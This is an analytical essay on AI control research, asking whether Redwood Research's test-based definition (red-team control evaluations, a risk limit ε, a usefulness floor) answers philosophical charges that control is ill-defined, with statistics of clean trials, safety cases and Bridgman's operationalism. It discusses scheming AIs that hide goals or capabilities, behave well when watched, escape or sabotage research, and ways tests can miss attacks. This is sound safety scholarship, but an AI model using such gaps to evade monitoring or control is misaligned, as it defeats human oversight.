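# Does a test-based definition of AI control answer the charge that control is ill-defined?

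## The charge against AI control and the definition offered in reply

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that studies how people can use a powerful AI system without disaster even if the system works against them. The term has had this meaning since about 2023, but the worry behind it is decades older. Philosophers and computer scientists have long doubted that "control" means anything definite when applied to a system smarter than the people who want to control it. Some think the idea is contradictory, while others object that the word is borrowed from engineering, where the things being controlled don't try to resist. Researchers at Redwood Research, a non-profit AI safety organisation, have since proposed a definition based on a test in which people play a hostile AI and try to defeat the safety measures. This is close to what philosophers of science call an operational definition,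 which defines a concept by the procedure used to detect or measure it.

### The control problem

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good wrote that the first "ultraintelligent" machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Müller (2020), in *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, considers this the first formulation of the fear that machines will take over. The philosopher Nick Bostrom turned Good's proviso into a research question in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an AI that greatly outperforms the best humans across most cognitive domains, including strategic planning and modelling other minds. The control problem is how the sponsor of a project to build one can ensure that it would realise the sponsor's goals.

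Bostrom split the control problem into two parts, as the reading guide *Superintelligence 13* explains. First, the sponsor has to get human developers to do what the sponsor wants, a problem any employer faces. Second, the developers have to get the AI to do what they want. Employers usually watch how their employees behave, but this is unreliable with an AI, because one that gains from a good record can behave well until it no longer needs one. Bostrom described two kinds of remedy. Capability control limits what the AI can do, and motivation selection shapes what it wants. John Danaher, in a commentary for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), stresses that developers would have to apply either remedy before the AI became superintelligent, since afterwards it could hold a decisive advantage over them.

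These problems would be easy to avoid if people were content not to build such machines. For this reason, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith pairs two goals in the first essay of his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?* The first is safety, meaning avoiding a scenario in which rogue AIs become the dominant actors on the planet. The second is access to the main benefits of superintelligent AI. In his view, pursuing those benefits can compromise safety.

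Writers have since used the phrase "control problem" in several senses. Müller distinguishes a narrow sense, how humans can remain in control of an AI once it is superintelligent, from a wide one, how they can make sure that an AI turns out to be good for them. In *On the Logical Impossibility of Solving the Control Problem*, Rudnick (2019) instead requires the power to control an AI arbitrarily, whether or not the purpose benefits anyone.

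### An AI that does not want to and an AI that cannot

In January 2024, Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris distinguished control from alignment more sharply in Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. They are concerned with scheming, by which they mean an AI deliberately acting to improve its chances of eventually seizing power and hiding that it is doing so. They describe two defences against this: alignment, which means the AI does not try to cause a catastrophe, and control, which means it could not cause one even if it tried. A scheming AI can cause a catastrophe only if its developers have failed at both.

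They compare this with a careful company, which assumes that a few of its employees are dishonest and limits the damage they can do, rather than trying to prove that everyone is honest. A discussion of their programme, *How useful is "AI Control" as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, contrasts alignment researchers, who try to lower the probability that an AI pursues goals in conflict with human values, with control researchers, who conservatively assume that it already does.

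Redwood Research uses "control" in a sense that resembles Bostrom's capability control, and so covers only part of what he called the control problem. An AI that is safe purely because it shares its makers' aims would solve the problem as Bostrom posed it, but Greenblatt and Shlegeris would not count it as under control if it were deployed with no safety measures. Critics who wrote before 2023 cannot have had this narrower sense in mind.

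### Two charges

The strongest version of the charge of contradiction holds that "a superintelligence under human control" is a contradiction in terms, like "a married bachelor". According to this argument, a superintelligence is by definition smarter than every human being. To control something is to limit what it can do, and nobody can limit a superintelligence without being at least as intelligent as it is. Any system that a human could control would therefore not be a superintelligence.

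Rudnick defends this argument and uses "impossible" in the strict sense that humans do not control a superintelligence in any possible world. He counts the inventor Ray Kurzweil as an ally because Kurzweil wrote in 2005 that intelligence is inherently impossible to control, and he reads George Dyson and Daniel Dennett in a similar way. Kurzweil and Dennett may be claiming less than Rudnick does, though. Rudnick allows that Kurzweil may have been using "impossible" in its everyday sense, and Dennett, as Rudnick quotes him, calls the task only "systematically difficult".

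The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy concludes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that people cannot *fully* control advanced AI, and that the best they can hope for is safer AI, never completely safe AI. In *Building Superintelligence Is Riskier Than Russian Roulette*, written for general readers, he and a co-author compare a human who hopes to control a superintelligence to an ant that hopes to control a football game going on around it. Yampolskiy's 2020 conclusion still allows for partial control, whereas Rudnick's rules it out, because Rudnick counts any way of limiting what the AI can do as control.

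The charge of misleading analogy rests on the exact notion of control that engineers already have. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) quotes a textbook formulation in which the objective is to make some output behave in a desired way by manipulating some input. Heat leaks from a boiler and gusts push an aircraft off course, but neither is timed to defeat the controller, whereas an AI agent with aims of its own could time its actions to do so. Speaking of "controlling" such an agent carries over the engineering expectation that, with enough care, the output will follow the input. There is no basis for that expectation when the agent may be working against the controller.

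Anthony Aguirre comes closest to this form of the charge. In his paper *Control Inversion*, he calls control "inherently adversarial", a contest that humans would lose to a faster and more strategic party whatever constraints they began with. He argues that a superintelligence would absorb power rather than grant it to its user as a tool does. Watson and Brezovec (2025), whose work Chin and colleagues discuss at length, go further. Writing about political and social systems, they argue that an outsider can only disturb a system, never command it. Chin and colleagues take a middle position. They think that engineering definitions suit little besides engineered systems, but they see no reason to give up the word, since a schoolteacher can be in control without the physical interventions that such definitions require.

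Borrowing the idea of control from engineering also has defenders. In *Out of Control*, Perrier (2025) argues that alignment research should center on formal optimal control theory, the mathematics of steering a system in the best way by some stated measure. The field's founders also thought about more than simple machines such as boilers. Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics, the study of control through feedback, asked whether any creator can "play a significant game with his own creature", a game in which the creature is also a player and the creator may lose. Adam Elkus reproduces the passage in *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* (2019).

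### The definition and its scope

Redwood's researchers first applied their approach in the December 2023 paper *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, which used a simple programming setting. The January 2024 essay gave the general case. A deployment of an AI is under control if its safety measures keep the chance of an unacceptable outcome below a stated limit even if the AI tries to defeat them. To check this, a developer runs a control evaluation. A red team of people, often helped by AI systems, plays the hostile AI and tries to cause the outcome that the measures should prevent, and the developer records how often it succeeds. If the red team is at least as good at finding attacks as the AI would be, and finds none that works, the developer has reason to think that the AI would find none either.

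*27 - AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (Filan, 2024), an interview, summarizes AI control as the idea that AI systems should be unable to take over the world even if they were trying to.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris were writing for readers who already took scheming seriously, and they wanted AI companies to commit to evaluations of this kind. They were not trying to refute Rudnick or Yampolskiy, but their definition is relevant to that older dispute because it states a condition that a deployment either meets or does not, and a way to test whether it does.

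They also limited their claim to "early transformatively useful" AIs, meaning the first AIs capable of substantially reducing the risk from later AIs, for instance by greatly speeding up safety research. Redwood Research acknowledges that the approach will not work for arbitrarily powerful AIs. It depends on work by humans and by weaker AIs that they trust. If the strongest AI is too far beyond their abilities, nobody will be able to make the measures both effective and practical, or to tell reliably whether they work.

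The upper limit of this range is unclear. In a reply to John Wentworth's essay *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris wrote that control techniques probably also reduce the risk from "moderately superintelligent" models, and added "whatever that means". Rudnick's argument concerns only superintelligence, so his subject overlaps with Redwood's only if the range extends that far.

### Four meanings of "ill-defined"

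Someone who calls control ill-defined may be making any of four complaints.

The concept may be *contradictory*, meaning that its own terms rule out every instance. A precise concept can have this flaw. "The largest prime number" is an exact phrase, but Euclid proved that there is no such number. Rudnick's argument also needs exact terms, because he derives the contradiction from the definition of superintelligence. A defender can answer him by describing a consistent case or by showing that one of his premises is false. More precise wording would help only if it did one of these.

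The concept of control may be *vague*, so that people cannot tell what falls under it, or people may use the one word for several things. Chin and colleagues make this complaint about the literature on AI risk, where they find that writers often discuss the loss of control at length without establishing what control is. The senses of control in their survey of other fields include a commander's authority over subordinate units, a manager's means of getting staff to carry out a strategy, and an engineer's inputs and outputs. Yampolskiy alone distinguishes four types of control over AI, as *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) recounts. Two of them are explicit control, in which the AI takes instructions literally, and delegated control, in which it acts on its own view of what humans would approve, without waiting for a command. A person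 could sensibly believe that humans will keep one of these and lose the other.

The concept may be *untestable*, meaning that it is consistent and exact but nobody can find out whether it applies. Redwood Research makes roughly this complaint about alignment, given the current state of the science. Anything an AI does under observation may be an attempt to look aligned. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect control to be easier to evaluate because it depends on what an AI is able to do. But they still have to account for an AI that hides its abilities, and they claim only that developers can measure those abilities well enough in early systems.

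The concept may instead be defined but cover the wrong thing. Wentworth objects that control research deals with deliberate scheming by early systems, whereas he expects most of the danger to come from elsewhere. Chin and colleagues have a broader worry. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and people could lose that ability through disruption alone, without any AI having gained control of anything. Aguirre also asks for more than safety from catastrophe. He says meaningful human control requires that people can understand the system, change its goals, set bounds to its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. A deployment could withstand a red team and still not meet this standard, because nobody understood its AI.

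A definition can answer one of these complaints without answering the others. Chin and colleagues begin from what people care about, which protects them against the complaint that they have defined the wrong thing. But they deliberately leave "plausible" and "reliable" to the context and to whoever sets the goal, so two observers of the same government could disagree about whether it is in control, with no agreed test to settle it. Redwood's definition instead specifies an outcome, a limit on its probability and an adversary, but includes nothing about people's goals beyond the outcomes they refuse to accept.

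Rudnick's charge is clearly one of contradiction. The charge of misleading analogy is harder to classify because the people who make it object to different things. If Watson and Brezovec are right that outsiders never command a system, control over an agent is close to a contradiction, however intelligent the agent is. Chin and colleagues object mainly that the word "control" has no settled meaning outside engineering. Aguirre's contrast between tools and opponents suggests that a definition made for tools would measure the wrong thing in an opponent. Anyone who offers the test-based definition as an answer to the analogy charge has to say which version they are answering.

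## What the definition says, part by part

Redwood's definition leaves open which outcomes count as unacceptable, what the limit on their probability is and how long it applies, and it does not mention whether the AI still does any useful work. With a symbol for each of these, a deployment D counts as controlled over a period T if

P(some outcome on list C | D, T, s) ≤ ε for every strategy s that the AI could carry out, and

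usefulness(D) ≥ U.

The vertical bar means "given". Whichever strategy the AI follows, the probability that the deployment leads to an outcome on C is at most ε, and D still yields at least usefulness U.

### The symbols

D stands for the whole deployment, which includes the AI, the tasks people give it, its permissions and the safety measures around it. Control is a property of D rather than of the AI alone, so the same AI could be under control when it corrects spelling offline and out of control when it has a company's passwords. Changing the model or adding a permission creates a new deployment, and the old test result does not necessarily apply to it.

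A limit on risk means little without a period T, because the total risk from a deployment with a fixed daily risk will eventually exceed any limit below 100%. The developer also has to decide whether harm after T counts. An AI might copy itself out of the company's computers on the last day of T and cause harm a year later. The developer could put the escape itself on list C. In a comment on *The Case Against AI Control Research*, Shlegeris gives escape and massive sabotage of research as examples of the "extreme subversion" he wants to prevent. A sceptic may wonder whether anyone can write C without already relying on the idea of control.

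A strategy s is a rule that specifies what the AI does in each situation it may meet, including when it behaves well and when it attacks. The words "for every strategy" make the definition a worst-case condition. Suppose an AI has ten strategies, nine of which never work and one of which succeeds 5% of the time. If ε is 1%, the deployment is not controlled, because one strategy succeeds more often than that. The average chance of success is 0.5%, but an AI trying to succeed won't choose at random.

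The strategies an AI "could carry out" must be those it is able to find and execute. A beginner at chess can physically make every move that would beat a grandmaster, but we wouldn't say she could win, because she has no way of finding those moves. An AI can likewise physically produce any string of text, including one that would cause a disaster. If all such strings counted as strategies, the definition would give the same result for a weak AI and a brilliant one with the same permissions. Whether a deployment is controlled therefore depends partly on how capable its AI is.

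### Why the definition needs a usefulness floor

Without U, a machine that is switched off would count as perfectly controlled, because it causes no outcome on any list. So would an AI whose every answer is discarded. Redwood's own wording sets no minimum for usefulness, but the purpose of the work implies one, since developers want control so that they can use powerful AIs. Shlegeris favours methods that improve "the safety-usefulness tradeoffs available when using AI". *Bounded Sovereignty and the Control Tax* (2026) sets targets for both safety and usefulness, with a catastrophic failure rate of at most 1% and success on at least 75% of tasks.

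The usefulness floor cannot apply to every strategy, though, because any AI could choose to do nothing useful, and no deployment would then qualify. The limit ε therefore has to hold for the AI's worst behaviour, while developers measure usefulness by how the AI actually behaves. This leaves a gap, because a scheming AI might work well while people are measuring its usefulness and badly afterwards. Shlegeris counts getting useful research out of such an AI as part of control research, but says that he and his colleagues have mostly studied how to prevent concentrated catastrophes, which is simpler for technical reasons.

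There may be no deployment of a given AI that meets both conditions, because every arrangement safe enough to satisfy ε could fall short of U. The definition specifies what would count as control but does not guarantee that control is achievable.

### Property, test and verdict

When people say that a test "showed the AI was under control", they conflate a property, a test and a verdict. The property in the formula concerns all the strategies the AI could carry out, including any that no human has thought of. A deployment has this property or lacks it whether or not anybody checks. In the test, the red team uses the strategies it finds to try to show that the deployment lacks the property. The verdict is the recorded result, k failures of the safety measures in n trials.

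A deployment that lacks the property can still pass the test if the red team misses a strategy that works or runs too few trials to reveal a rare failure. The test can also fail a deployment that has the property. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) notes that a red team can use knowledge and means of acting that the AI lacks, and can learn from its failed attempts. If the red team succeeds only because of these advantages, the AI might not have succeeded. Developers may accept this second kind of error because it makes the deployment somewhat less useful but doesn't put anyone in danger.

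Inferring from a test result whether a system is controlled takes statistics as well as a good red team. Unless ε, the permitted failure rate, is zero, a genuine failure does not prove that the system exceeds it. One failure in 300 trials is compatible with a true failure rate well below 1%, and a test with no failures is compatible with a rate above zero.

### A worked example

Suppose a red team attacks a deployment 300 times, each time on a fresh task, and the safety measures never fail. If the true failure rate were 1% per trial, the chance of seeing no failures in 300 trials would be 0.99^300, or about 5%. At any higher failure rate, the chance would be smaller. Statisticians therefore call 1% the 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

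*Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives the exact bound after n clean trials as 1 − α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05. The rule of three closely approximates this bound as 3/n. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how drug regulators use the rule to put an upper bound on the risk of a side effect that no patient in a trial has had.

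The bound is a ceiling on the failure rate, and the true rate could be far lower. After only 30 clean trials the ceiling would be almost 10%, even for a deployment that never fails. The 95% describes how reliable the method is, not the chance that this deployment's failure rate is below the ceiling. That chance also depends on what people had reason to believe before the test.

Suppose the deployment will carry out 1,000 tasks, a failure on any of them means an outcome on C, and the true failure rate is 1% per task. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) gives the expected number of failures as the failure rate multiplied by the volume of use, which is ten here. If the tasks are independent, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.99^1000, or about 99.996%, so a test result that seemed good for one task makes an outcome on C almost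 certain over the whole deployment.

To keep the total risk to 1% over 1,000 tasks, the rate per task has to be about 0.001%. The table shows how many clean trials it takes to bring the 95% upper bound down that far. The trial counts for each rate come from Kaur (2026), *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*.

| Tasks in the deployment | Highest rate per task for a total risk of 1% | Clean trials needed |
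|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 299 |
| 10 | about 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 100 | about 0.01% | 29,956 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001% | 299,572 |

However many tasks a deployment has, a developer who relies on clean trials alone would have to run about 300 times as many trials. Rehearsing the whole deployment 300 times takes the same amount of work.

Kaur also calculates what a developer could learn from at most 100,000 independent trials. If the suspected failure rate is below about 0.0014%, even 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds of that rate against a rate half as large. The 0.001% in the example is below this threshold.

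These figures assume an AI that can attack on every task. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* observes that in practice people will probably catch failed attempts, so the AI may get few chances. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success, people notice half of the failed ones, and they shut the AI down the first time they notice. The AI's total chance of success is then about 2%, however many tasks remain. This is why the formula refers to whole strategies over a period, and why a failure rate per attempt can mislead in either direction.

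Skilled testers can also learn more from each trial. Kaur counts an expert's whole campaign as one trial, since each attempt within it builds on the last. If a campaign would succeed against 90% of seriously flawed deployments and 10% of acceptable ones, its failure cuts the odds of a serious flaw by a factor of nine. Three separate campaigns that all fail cut them by a factor of 729. Kaur chose these rates as illustrations, and a developer would have to measure the real ones. To measure the success rate against flawed deployments, the developer would try the procedure on a case known to be bad. Kaur says laboratories routinely build such reference cases but almost never report the rate.

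### What the example assumes

The example treats the trials as independent, but red teams often try variations on one idea, so if one variation fails the others probably will too. Kaur gives a standard correction, under which 300 trials in families of 25, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 88 independent ones. The ceiling then rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

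Some correlations between trials weaken the test more. For example, a software fault might disable a safety measure for one week in every hundred. A red team could run 300,000 trials in a week when the measure works, find no failures, and still have no evidence about whether the fault exists.

Links between the tasks in the deployment matter less. The total risk is never more than the sum of the risks on each task, so a 0.001% risk per task keeps the total over 1,000 tasks to at most about 1%, whether or not the tasks are independent. At 1% per task, failure is almost certain if the tasks are independent. If they all failed together or not at all, the chance of any failure would be only 1%, but the expected number of failures would still be ten, because there would be a 1% chance of 1,000 failures.

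The trials also have to resemble the deployment. Kaur shows that a clean record under one set of conditions places no limit on failures under another, unless there is some reason to connect the two. A situation that almost never comes up in the trials might come up constantly in deployment. Control evaluations avoid one version of this problem, in which an AI recognises the test and behaves well, because the red team supplies the bad behaviour. The tasks, the tools and the people watching can still differ from those in the deployment.

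Someone also has to recognise a failure when it happens. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical researchers to ask, when a trial found no harm, how thoroughly anyone looked for it. The same question applies when testing an attack meant to go unnoticed.

Repeated testing can also mislead. A developer who finds a failure will normally try to fix it and test again. Suppose that none of the fixes work and the true failure rate stays at 1%. Each round of 300 trials has about a 5% chance of producing no failures, so over 20 rounds the chance of at least one such result is about 63%. If the developer reports only the last round, the stated confidence is wrong.

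Li, Hays and colleagues (2026), in *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, present a method for estimating the chance that the next output contains a kind of failure nobody has yet seen. Developers can look at their results as they go, because the method's upper bound on that chance remains valid whenever they decide to stop testing. The basic method requires independent inputs drawn from the same distribution as the deployment, though Li and colleagues extend it to known differences between test and use. An AI that behaves differently in deployment creates a difference the developer does not know about.

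### Which parts are choices

Choosing C, ε and U requires value judgements. Measurements can inform those judgements, but experiments can't determine how many deaths are unacceptable or how much risk a benefit is worth.

For C, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI presents this high threshold as a choice. The threshold may change, since eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting its safety rules. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses a different list, which combines the catastrophic risks named in a Californian law with the systemic risks in the EU's AI Act.

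A more theoretical proposal, *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026), requires results to fall below a baseline to count as catastrophic, and also considers how far below they fall. If any shortfall counted, a robot that knocked over a vase would have caused a catastrophe. Different baselines would still produce different lists of catastrophic results.

The choice of ε can by itself decide whether a deployment counts as controlled. Suppose everyone agrees that the AI's best strategy has a 0.5% chance of success. Someone who sets ε at 1% would call the deployment controlled, and someone who sets it at 0.1% would not. They disagree only about how much risk to accept. A similar disagreement can arise over U, between people who need the AI's work urgently and people who would bear the harm.

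Once people have fixed C, ε and U, and described D and T, it is a matter of fact whether any strategy open to the AI breaks the limit. Before that, "this AI is controlled" is incomplete, like "this bridge is strong enough" without a specified load. An engineer's calculation is still objective even though someone else chose the load.

The verdict also requires a judgement about how much evidence is enough. Kaur derives the answer from how bad two mistakes are relative to each other. A regulator who starts with even odds and thinks that deploying an unsafe system is 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay needs evidence strong enough to shift the odds by a factor of 100. That takes 915 clean trials to distinguish a failure rate of 1% from one of 0.5%, and 92,097 to distinguish 0.01% from 0.005%. The amount of evidence required affects when it is reasonable to believe that the deployment has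 the property, but not whether the deployment has it.

### Safety cases

Clean trials alone can seldom establish that a risk is very low, so developers need to combine them with other evidence, usually in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries used them long before AI developers did. *Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) adapted the idea to advanced AI, where the argument has to show that the systems are unlikely to cause a catastrophe.

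A control evaluation can supply one step of such an argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) says that a reliable safety case based on control needs a well-designed control evaluation and a definition of the undesired outcomes. It finds that focusing on catastrophes makes those outcomes easier to define, though still hard. Someone making the full argument would state C, ε, U, D and T, report the verdict, and defend the assumptions that lead from the verdict to the property, so a critic could say exactly which step fails.

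OpenAI took up the idea for training in September 2026. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage at which a model learns from rewards. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be difficult. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines do not cover deployment inside or outside the company.

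The guidelines also require people to challenge the safety case itself. According to 卜淑情's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a member of another team writes a dissenting report on each safety case, and any senior leader who reviews it can veto the run. If a new problem might invalidate the safety case, the company must start a plan to pause the affected runs. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz doubted that all this would be enough but thought that, if fully implemented, it would be "miles ahead" of current practice.

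By 18 November, OpenAI was saying it had introduced safety cases. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. The company also has its strongest models attack its containment, which is close to a control evaluation. But it relies on containment and monitoring mainly during training, and gives alignment more weight as models gain wider access. A model that passes the later reviews may therefore be safe partly because it behaves well. That may be a sound reason to release it, but it does not show that the deployment is controlled in Redwood's sense, which requires the measures to hold even if the AI tries to undermine them.

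Outsiders now examine some of the evidence. OpenAI signed agreements with four independent assessors on 16 November and said their work would complement its safety cases. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but objected that they have less than the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, have since proposed requiring every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards before any of its models passes a set level of capability. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek report of 1 December, says they left open how to enforce this.

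## What defining a concept by a test can and cannot do

Redwood's definition covers every strategy an AI could carry out, but a red team tries only some of them. A developer could close this gap by defining "controlled" as having passed a control evaluation and nothing more. The Harvard physicist P. W. Bridgman defined scientific concepts in general this way in *The logic of modern physics* (1927). He wrote that "the concept is synonymous with the corresponding set of operations", meaning the steps people carry out to measure something or to decide whether a term applies. Most philosophers had turned against this view, known as operationalism, by the middle of the twentieth century, but psychologists still use a weaker version every day. The two versions differ on what a control evaluation achieves.

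### Broken gauges and distant flashes

When Bridgman took up the physics of high pressures after 1905, experimenters had been unable to get past 3,000 kilograms per square centimetre, nearly 3,000 times atmospheric pressure, according to the Nobel Prize's *Award ceremony speech* (1946). He eventually reached pressures almost 100 times higher than anyone before him, and every existing gauge failed. He had to devise a new measure of pressure each time he broke his own records, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Operationalism* (2009). Until he had a gauge that worked, he couldn't know what pressure he had reached. That problem could easily lead someone to doubt that "pressure" means anything definite where no gauge works.

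He found the same lesson in Einstein's special theory of relativity. Earlier physicists took simultaneity to be a relation between two events only. Einstein asked how anyone would establish that two events far apart were simultaneous. One way is to stand midway between two flashes and see whether their light arrives at the same moment. But a second observer, moving relative to the first, can follow the same procedure just as carefully and get a different answer. Whether two distant flashes were simultaneous therefore depends on the observer's motion.

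Bridgman thought physicists should have been ready for this. If they had asked earlier how anyone judges simultaneity, they would have noticed the observer's part in it and left room for what Einstein found. Instead they had followed Newton, who defined absolute time by its properties, as something that flows evenly without regard to anything external. Bridgman objected that nobody knows in advance whether nature contains anything with those properties. He called absolute time meaningless rather than non-existent, because every way of measuring time is relative to something. The mathematician W. K. Clifford had asked whether everything in the solar system might be changing size together as it moves through space. Bridgman called this question meaningless too, because the rulers would also change and no measurement could settle it.

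### Several lengths under one name

Bridgman's main example was length. To measure a house lot, a person lays a rod along it end over end and counts how many times it fits. Even this takes precautions, because the rod expands when warm and sags under its own weight.

To measure a large piece of land, a surveyor measures one base line with a tape, sights distant points from both ends of it, and calculates the other distances from the angles. This assumes that light travels in straight lines and that light beams obey Euclid's geometry. The mathematician Carl Friedrich Gauss checked part of this assumption by measuring the angles of a large triangle on the Earth's surface, and found that they added up to 180 degrees within the error of his instruments. Nobody had checked the sides of such a triangle with rods.

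Astronomers can't make even this partial comparison. They calculate the distance to the moon from a triangle but observe only two of its angles. For remote stars, they rely on a relation between brightness and spectrum that they established among nearer stars and assume holds further out.

Very small lengths raise similar problems. Physicists calculated that the layers of atoms in one crystal are about 3 × 10⁻⁸ cm apart by putting X-ray measurements into an equation from the wave theory of light. Bridgman was reassured that they could use such figures to work out the weights of atoms and correctly predict the densities of other crystals. He was less happy about the diameter of an electron, which they calculated from the equations of electrodynamics. To check that those equations hold at such a small scale, a physicist would first need an independent way to measure lengths there.

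Bridgman concluded that people who use different sets of operations have different concepts and, strictly speaking, should give them different names. They may keep one name for convenience if the operations give the same results wherever both can be carried out, but the results may still differ elsewhere. Measuring the length of a moving object is an example. A passenger with a metre stick can board a slow tram and measure it as if it were standing still. For very fast objects, Einstein used synchronised clocks and observers who note where the two ends are at the same instant. Both procedures give the same length when the object is at rest. As its speed increases, Einstein's method gives a shorter length, while riding along with a stick, as far as anyone could tell, does not.

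### Three objections

The most basic objection is that there is more to a concept than the way people measure it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that everyone could agree to define length by the standard metre in Paris, yet the definition would leave out much of what they mean by length. *Operationism again* argues that two people with two rulers, or one person measuring twice, never do exactly the same thing. To say that they measured the same quantity, they must think of length as something apart from each act of measuring it. Bridgman's claim also troubled psychologists who liked his approach. In a passage from *Cumulative Record* quoted by the B. F. Skinner Foundation, B. F. Skinner wrote that the claim "cannot be taken literally", but that nobody had found an equally explicit replacement.

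Einstein's objection was a reply to Bridgman, who had accused him of abandoning, in the general theory of relativity, the care over measurement that made the special theory so convincing. In *Einstein's Reply to Criticisms* (1949), Einstein answered that a physical theory need only imply some testable assertions. No theory had ever allowed a separate test of every assertion it contains, and he thought none could. Earlier in the essay, he imagines the mathematician Henri Poincaré making a related point about rulers. Real rulers bend and expand, so physicists correct for heat and strain using physical laws that already assume a geometry. Anyone who tests geometry with a ruler is therefore testing those laws as well.

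Bridgman had conceded some of this in 1927. Nobody can observe the stress inside a solid block directly, because cutting it open turns the inside into a surface. Physicists calculate the stress from the forces on the outside. Bridgman still counted it as physically real because it also has effects that aren't used in the calculation. A transparent block under stress changes how light passes through it, and a block under too much stress breaks. He would not call the electric field physically real. Physicists define the field at a point by the force on a small charge placed there, and he knew of no other evidence for it. He admitted that nearly every physicist disagreed with him.

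Carl Hempel, a philosopher of science, objected in 1966 that if every procedure has its own concept, as Bridgman's rule requires, there will be endless concepts of length and of temperature, and scientists will lose the simple, unified account of nature they want. Hempel also argued that scientists often need to revise a test in light of the laws they discover, and they can't do that if every revised test belongs to a new concept.

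The potter Josiah Wedgwood ran into this problem in the eighteenth century, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes. His kilns were too hot for mercury thermometers, so he measured their heat by how much pieces of clay shrank. His scale began above the boiling point of mercury, so it did not overlap with the scale of ordinary thermometers. By Bridgman's rule he had a new concept and did not need to relate it to the old one, but he and everyone else wanted to know what his readings were in Fahrenheit. They had good reason to think that both scales measured the same thing, since people heat a kiln with the same sort of fire that warms a room, only for longer.

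Wedgwood used the expansion of silver to link his clay scale to the Fahrenheit scale, and arrived at 21,877°F for one of his furnaces. The chemist John Frederic Daniell replied that Wedgwood's figures put the melting point of silver several times higher than red heat, although chemists who had ruined silver crucibles knew that silver melts soon after it glows bright red. Daniell could say that the clay scale was wrong only because he and Wedgwood meant more by "temperature" than a reading on that scale.

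### The version that survived

Bridgman gave up the strong claim within about a decade. In 1938 he wrote that equating meanings with operations was "obviously going too far when taken out of context". He now thought that to know what he meant by a term was to know the conditions under which he would use it. At a symposium in 1953 he said he had only a historical connection with operationalism and felt he had "created a Frankenstein". He still thought it better to analyse science in terms of what people do than in terms of objects. By the end of the 1950s he could not understand how he had once hoped to protect physics against every surprising new idea.

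Psychologists had found a use for operational definitions that doesn't depend on the strong claim. Edward Tolman, who studied how rats solve problems, measured hunger by the time since the last feeding. He didn't deny that hunger is a feeling, but he needed something he could vary in an experiment. *Of Immortal Mythological Beasts* (Green, 1992) reports that psychology students are still taught to measure loudness of voice or blood pressure when they cannot measure anger directly. Researchers who do this know that people can raise their voices for other reasons, such as to be heard over a lawnmower.

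The philosopher Uljana Feest writes in *Operationism in psychology* (2005), as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that such researchers were "partially and temporarily specifying their usage of certain concepts". They state which observations they will treat as signs of what they are studying, and expect to revise the list as they learn more. Her main example is memory, as she explains in an interview by Sutton (2025), *Scientific research, in my mind, is still a human activity at heart*. Researchers first identified implicit memory as the kind that shows up in priming tests, in which an earlier experience affects a later response. This let them start studying it before they understood what it was.

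From the 1950s, many psychologists measured a single concept in several ways and checked whether the results agreed. *Operationism again* argues that this practice does not rescue operationalism, because checking for agreement makes sense only if the concept is something apart from the measures. That is a fair criticism of Bridgman's strong claim, but not of Feest's reading, in which the measures were only ever signs of something else.

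### If "controlled" means "passed"

If Bridgman's view is applied strictly to AI, "this deployment is controlled" means that it passed a specified control evaluation. The specification would have to cover who is on the red team, what tools and how much time they have, which tasks they attack, how many trials they run and how many failures are acceptable. Anyone with the protocol and the records could then check whether a deployment counts as controlled. This answers the complaint that control is vague. It also answers the complaint that control is untestable, because under this definition there is no fact about control beyond the test result.

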